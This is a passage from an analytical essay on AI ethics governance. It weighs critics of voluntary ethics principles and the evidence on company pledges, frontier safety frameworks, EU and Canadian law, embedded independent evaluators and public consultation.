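The clearest evidence that anyone has used the guide comes from CHU Sainte-Justine, a children's hospital in Montreal. In *Guide sur l'intégration et l'utilisation éthique de l'IA*, Finley-Roy, Sylvestre and Hamouche based the hospital's two reflection tools partly on the earlier guide and partly on a self-assessment form from another Montreal hospital. They replaced the Declaration's ten principles with six adapted from the World Health Organization and added worked cases, such as one about a psychiatrist who uses an app to follow a patient with depression.

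Some of their changes repair weaknesses in the original. Staff must ask whether patients have accessible ways to seek redress after an error, a question missing from the 2021 guide. The hospital may have to abandon a system that does not deliver what it expected. A separate procedure requires an individual assessment of each AI project. The hospital therefore combines reflection with some institutional control, as Marchildon and colleagues recommend, though it still largely supervises itself.

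This shows that the guide was useful to other people writing guides. Marchildon judges ethical commitments by whether practice follows, and the guide has not yet publicly met that test. There is no known published evaluation of how many teams have completed it or whether any changed a system as a result. Outsiders also cannot ask the organisation that commissioned it what it did with the answers, because that organisation is unnamed.

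### Later texts from Marchildon and Obvia

In the ethics chapter of Obvia's 2025 overview, Marchildon, Williams-Jones and Affdal apply the argument to health care. They find general principles hard to apply because medical situations are so complex, and they want training for the people who will face the problems. They write that declaring an intention to use "responsible AI" is not enough, and that patients and professionals should help identify the ethical issues in each situation. They also warn against treating AI as a magic solution, since paying doctors for longer consultations might improve their relations with patients more than a chatbot would.

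The position is mostly the same as in 2024, but the emphasis is different. Marchildon, Williams-Jones and Affdal call for stronger regulatory oversight, but they warn against rigid approaches and say little about penalties. This may be because they are writing about health care, where doctors and hospitals already answer to regulators in a way that AI companies do not.

The 2025 chapter also goes further than the 2024 report in doubting the principles themselves. The report mainly faulted companies for not doing what the charters say. The chapter describes researchers who think the usual principle of autonomy overlooks harms rooted in colonisation, and who prefer to think of autonomy in terms of people's relations with one another. One of its closing questions is whether putting principles into practice would be enough for responsible AI in health care.

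Obvia as an institution has been more willing to praise its tools. In *Consultation gouvernementale sur les priorités nationales en matière d'intelligence artificielle*, its October 2025 submission to the federal government, Saba and Langlois (2025) present the guide as a way for teams to identify ethical issues at every stage of a system's life. They say that Obvia's tools and guides have made it easier to bring ethical principles into organisations' practices, but give no figures. Marchildon did not co-write the submission. Earlier that year, Langlois was more cautious, writing in the foreword to the overview that ethical frameworks without training or accountability can end up just making bad practices look better.

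Others besides Marchildon have continued to demand control. In the ethics chapter of Obvia's 2026 overview, Affdal, Haidar and Marceau discuss AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. They call for clear rules, independent audits and sanctions for those who do not comply.

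## Where other critics disagree, and what the evidence shows

Few critics of AI ethics principles think that publishing a list of them is enough. Critics disagree about whether AI ethics is worth repairing and how much of its work should be handled by law instead.

### Critics who would give up on principles

Luke Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, calls AI ethics principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. He thinks they are meaningless because a company can define "justice" or "sustainability" to suit a product it has already designed. One of his examples is the Montreal Declaration's principle that AI should promote the well-being of all sentient creatures. Information technology helps people communicate and trade, but its carbon emissions harm other creatures.

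Munn considers the principles isolated because engineers learn little ethics at university and then join an industry with a poor record on sexism and racism. A code about a single product addresses neither problem. He considers the principles toothless because companies face no penalty for breaking them, and following them rarely threatens revenue. He also considers them dangerous because they take money and people away from better work, such as auditing AI systems or studying the systems of oppression behind them.

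Some of his evidence concerns individual developers. He cites an experiment by McNamara and colleagues in which telling software students and professionals to consider their profession's code of ethics made no discernible difference. Vakkuri and colleagues interviewed people at five companies developing AI, all of whom said that ethics mattered but that their own development practices took no account of it. Neither study tested a principle that a manager or regulator was enforcing, so they mainly show that a code does little by itself.

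Marchildon and colleagues cite Munn as part of a growing scepticism about AI ethics, and they agree with him that violating the principles has no consequences. But they also use the Montreal Declaration's demand for democratic scrutiny to make a specific complaint against OpenAI, which should be impossible if the principles are meaningless, as Munn argues. His objection is stronger against one-word principles such as "beneficence" than against requirements like this one. His claim that the principles waste resources also needs more support, since a company that stopped writing them might spend the savings on marketing.

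Éric Martin (2021), in *L'éthique de l'intelligence artificielle, ou la misère de la philosophie 2.0*, objects to AI ethics even when the ethicists are sincere. His title recalls Karl Marx's attack on Pierre-Joseph Proudhon, whom Marx accused of criticising capitalism without challenging its foundations. Martin, who teaches at a Quebec college, thinks AI ethicists repeat Proudhon's mistake. He sees AI as a new strategy for accumulating capital and controlling people. He argues that ethicists arrive after others have decided to develop it, treat technology as a neutral tool and propose limits on its use, which makes the development look harmless and helps it gain "social acceptability". He thinks public consultations have the same fault because they collect the views of particular groups and leave out class conflict and the wider political context.

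Like Marchildon, Martin blames the economic system more than anyone's character. However, Marchildon and colleagues want citizens to help judge the social acceptability of AI systems, while Martin thinks AI ethics exists to produce that acceptability. He does not believe technology must always dominate people, but he thinks only a different form of society could put it under democratic control, a standard no charter, audit or statute could meet.

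His theory is also hard to test. If a consultation approves a system, he can say it manufactured consent, and if it imposes conditions, he can say it made the system more palatable. The clearest evidence against the theory would be a consultation that rejected a system outright and whose decision stood.

### Critics who would rebuild AI ethics

Jocelyn Maclure and Alexis Morin-Martel of McGill University accept that non-binding codes don't seem to have improved practice, but they deny that AI ethics can only lead to ethics washing. In the paper announced in McGill's *New Publication* (2025), they argue that AI ethics should focus more on how organisations make decisions and less on instilling principles in practitioners. They also want binding law to support it, because law gives organisations a motive to change and helps settle what broad principles mean. The second reason is a good answer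 to Munn, since a court that has to decide whether a hiring program is fair must also decide what "fair" means.

Marchildon also wants binding law and ethical reflection inside organisations, so the disagreement is mostly about where to start. She puts more weight on developers' ethical competence, whereas Maclure and Morin-Martel would begin with procedures. The interviews that Munn cites somewhat support starting with procedures, because those developers already thought ethics was important and it still had no place in their work. Maclure and Morin-Martel also published a French chapter on the same theme, listed in McGill's *New Publication* (2026), in a volume honouring Marchildon's co-author Luc Bégin.

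Thomas Ferretti, in *An institutionalist approach to AI ethics*, gives a different reason for putting government regulation ahead of self-regulation. He argues that legitimate democratic processes must validate the principles of AI ethics. On this view, something is wrong with companies choosing the principles, even if they choose good ones and follow them.

Sabourin Laflamme and Bruneault (2022), in *Droit et soft ethics dans l'encadrement normatif de l'IA*, defend non-binding ethics as a complement to law. They borrow the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between "hard ethics", which helps decide what the law should be, and "soft ethics", which goes beyond existing law to evaluate whether a particular system is desirable even though it is legal. They concede that ethics washing is real. But the AI laws then under discussion in Canada and Europe would have required strict assessment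 only of high-risk systems, leaving out most AI systems, including many that could still cause ethical and social problems.

They also worry about "ethics bashing", Elettra Bietti's term for the opposite error of dismissing AI ethics altogether. The 2024 report that Sabourin Laflamme later co-wrote with Marchildon takes a similar view of ethics and law. The danger is that a company facing no law can describe whatever it does as soft ethics. Sylvie Delacroix and Ben Wagner warn that ethical initiatives can become just a way to avoid regulation unless their relationship to existing law is clear.

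Biddle and colleagues ask how to tell a working ethics office from a symbolic one. Like Marchildon, they judge conduct rather than motives. In their account, an office has power if it helps the organisation cope with uncertainty, is hard to replace and does work that other departments depend on. An investigator should ask whether it can refuse a project, and whether it ever has. Google's 2019 advisory council would have failed this test, since its unpaid outside members were to meet four times a year and give advice that engineers could ignore.

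A powerful office can still serve as cover. It may have too few staff, waive its own rules when a deadline is close, or help hide misconduct. Outsiders usually need internal records to discover this, and regulators can get them more easily than consumers can. The test therefore works best where the state already has some of the powers Marchildon wants to give it.

### Do voluntary commitments change what companies do?

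In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent.

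The companies did best where disclosure helped them sell. All 16 reported what their models could do, but none met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights from theft, and the average was 17 percent. The average for watermarking and related ways of identifying AI-made content was 92 percent, but this is misleading because companies with no image or audio models passed automatically. The average among the eight companies that had such models was 84 percent.

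These scores could be too low, since a company may protect its weights without saying how. They could also be too high, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for fairly minimal steps. More importantly, they did not score the companies before the pledge, so they can't tell how much the pledge changed the companies' behavior. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, while the next eight averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

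OpenAI's first place is awkward for Marchildon and colleagues, who used the company as their main example of practice not matching talk. They could reply that companies earn these scores by publishing documents. But they had criticised OpenAI for its lack of transparency, and on this measure it was more transparent than its competitors.

A later pledge gives somewhat better evidence of an effect. After the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies had promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. Eight had not published a framework by the time of *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Of the twelve that had, Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023 and Google DeepMind did so a few days before the summit, so the pledge may have influenced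 the other nine.

The frameworks are weak. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, and the study assessed what companies had written, not what they did. But a company that matched the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so better frameworks were possible.

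Much of the weakness is in the wording. Many companies say only that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why. In February 2026 Anthropic, which had scored highest in their study, dropped its promise not to train more powerful models unless it had adequate safeguards in advance, as Billy Perrigo reported in *Time*. This supports Marchildon's case against self-regulation, because a company can withdraw its own promises.

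Munn goes too far in calling AI ethics principles "useless", since the Seoul pledge probably led several companies to write down rules that outsiders can now criticise. There is much weaker evidence that pledges made companies do anything costly.

### Do voluntary commitments delay binding law or prepare for it?

Legislators have made some voluntary commitments part of the law, building on documents that companies were already writing. Under the EU's AI Act, makers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires a risk framework that meets set criteria. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish such frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework.

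A problem with California's SB-53 is that fining companies for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to write rules that are hard to break. Stelling and colleagues note that the law remains unclear on what counts as a violation. A promise that the company "may consider" a pause would be difficult to enforce. SB-53 specifies subjects that a framework must cover, but the company still writes the commitments.

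The evidence for delay comes mainly from lobbying. Marchildon and colleagues cite the business scholar David Vogel, who thinks a responsible company should support laws for its industry even when they reduce its profits. They contrast that standard with the lobbying during the final negotiations on the AI Act. In 2023 Perrigo reported in *Time* that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the Act, including by arguing that its general-purpose systems were not in themselves high-risk. Altman was then publicly calling for AI regulation.

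In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that makers of foundation models should follow codes of conduct, at first without sanctions. Critics of ethics washing fear this kind of self-regulation. But the proposal largely failed, and the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes binding duties on these makers.

The 2026 postponement is harder to interpret. An amendment moved most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (*The National Law Review*, July 2026). Lobbying may have influenced the delay, since the heads of more than forty European companies had asked for a two-year pause a year earlier. But the European Commission also had another reason, which was that the technical standards companies needed to comply were late.

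Even if the lobbying caused the delay, that does not show that voluntary ethics did. The companies complained about complicated rules and competitiveness, and did not mainly argue that their own principles made the law unnecessary. The same amendment added a ban on AI "nudification" apps, so legislators were still willing to forbid some uses of AI.

The timing of Canada's voluntary code for generative AI is also weak evidence that the code stopped legislation. The government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, then published the code in September 2023 as a stopgap until the law took effect. The bill lapsed in January 2025 because Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued when he announced his resignation, which ended all unfinished government bills.

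The bill was already in trouble by then. Marchildon and colleagues note that its original text did not define the "high-impact" systems it was supposed to regulate. Industry and civil society both objected, and the government had to propose amendments to its own bill. These problems would explain the slow progress even without the code. The code may have made the matter seem less urgent, but there is no good evidence that it did. In June 2025 the new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said Canada would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation". He emphasized economic growth more than the success of the voluntary code.

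Voluntary norms may also do harm by making people take warnings about AI less seriously. In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, Floridi argues that international AI governance suffers from too many declarations and advisory bodies without binding authority, and that repeated urgent warnings lose credibility when no binding rules follow. He exempts soft law that advances towards binding rules. The risk frameworks have done so in Europe and California, but Canada's code did not lead to the law it was meant to precede.

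### Can outside scrutiny and participation avoid becoming a façade?

In "An update on independent evaluators" (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an Anthropic employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

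OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in "Our first phase of embedded assessments" (November 2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These evaluators are in a much better position than Google's council was, because they work inside the companies and can tell the public what they find. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners regulators station inside banks. The comparison is too generous, because a bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change, and the bank can't decline the examination. METR has to rely on the public, customers or legislators to react to its reports. Marchildon and colleagues want the law to require an external audit, which would be closer to the banking model.

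Some limits on publication are reasonable, since a report could reveal a security flaw or a customer's data. But a company could also use them to hide bad news, by removing an evaluator's main conclusion or delaying a report until after the model's release. Evaluators could guard against this by stating how much the company cut and how long it made them wait. The agreed scope also matters, because an evaluator can report honestly on the questions it was allowed to study and still miss the important one. Both arrangements are too new to have much of a record.

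Public consultation has a similar weakness, because the organiser usually decides what to do with the results. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, describes an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot. The researchers trained one model on the public's rules and another on Anthropic's own. The first showed less social bias and was about as capable as the second.

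The participants had therefore produced rules that worked. Anthropic did not adopt all of them, but it said in 2024 that it had given its Claude 3 models one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, so the exercise had a small but real effect. The experiment does not answer Martin's objection, because the participants could suggest how a chatbot should behave but had no say over whether Anthropic should release one.

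Governments can also consult badly. Canada's government held no public consultation on the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act before introducing it. In October 2025 it gave the public thirty days to comment on a new national AI strategy, and Obvia wrote its submission for that consultation. Civil society groups objected that this was too short and that the accompanying task force favoured industry. A short deadline suits organisations that already employ people to write submissions and is hardest on the people Marchildon and colleagues most want to include. To show that such a consultation was more than a façade, a government would need to publish which proposals it accepted and rejected, and why.
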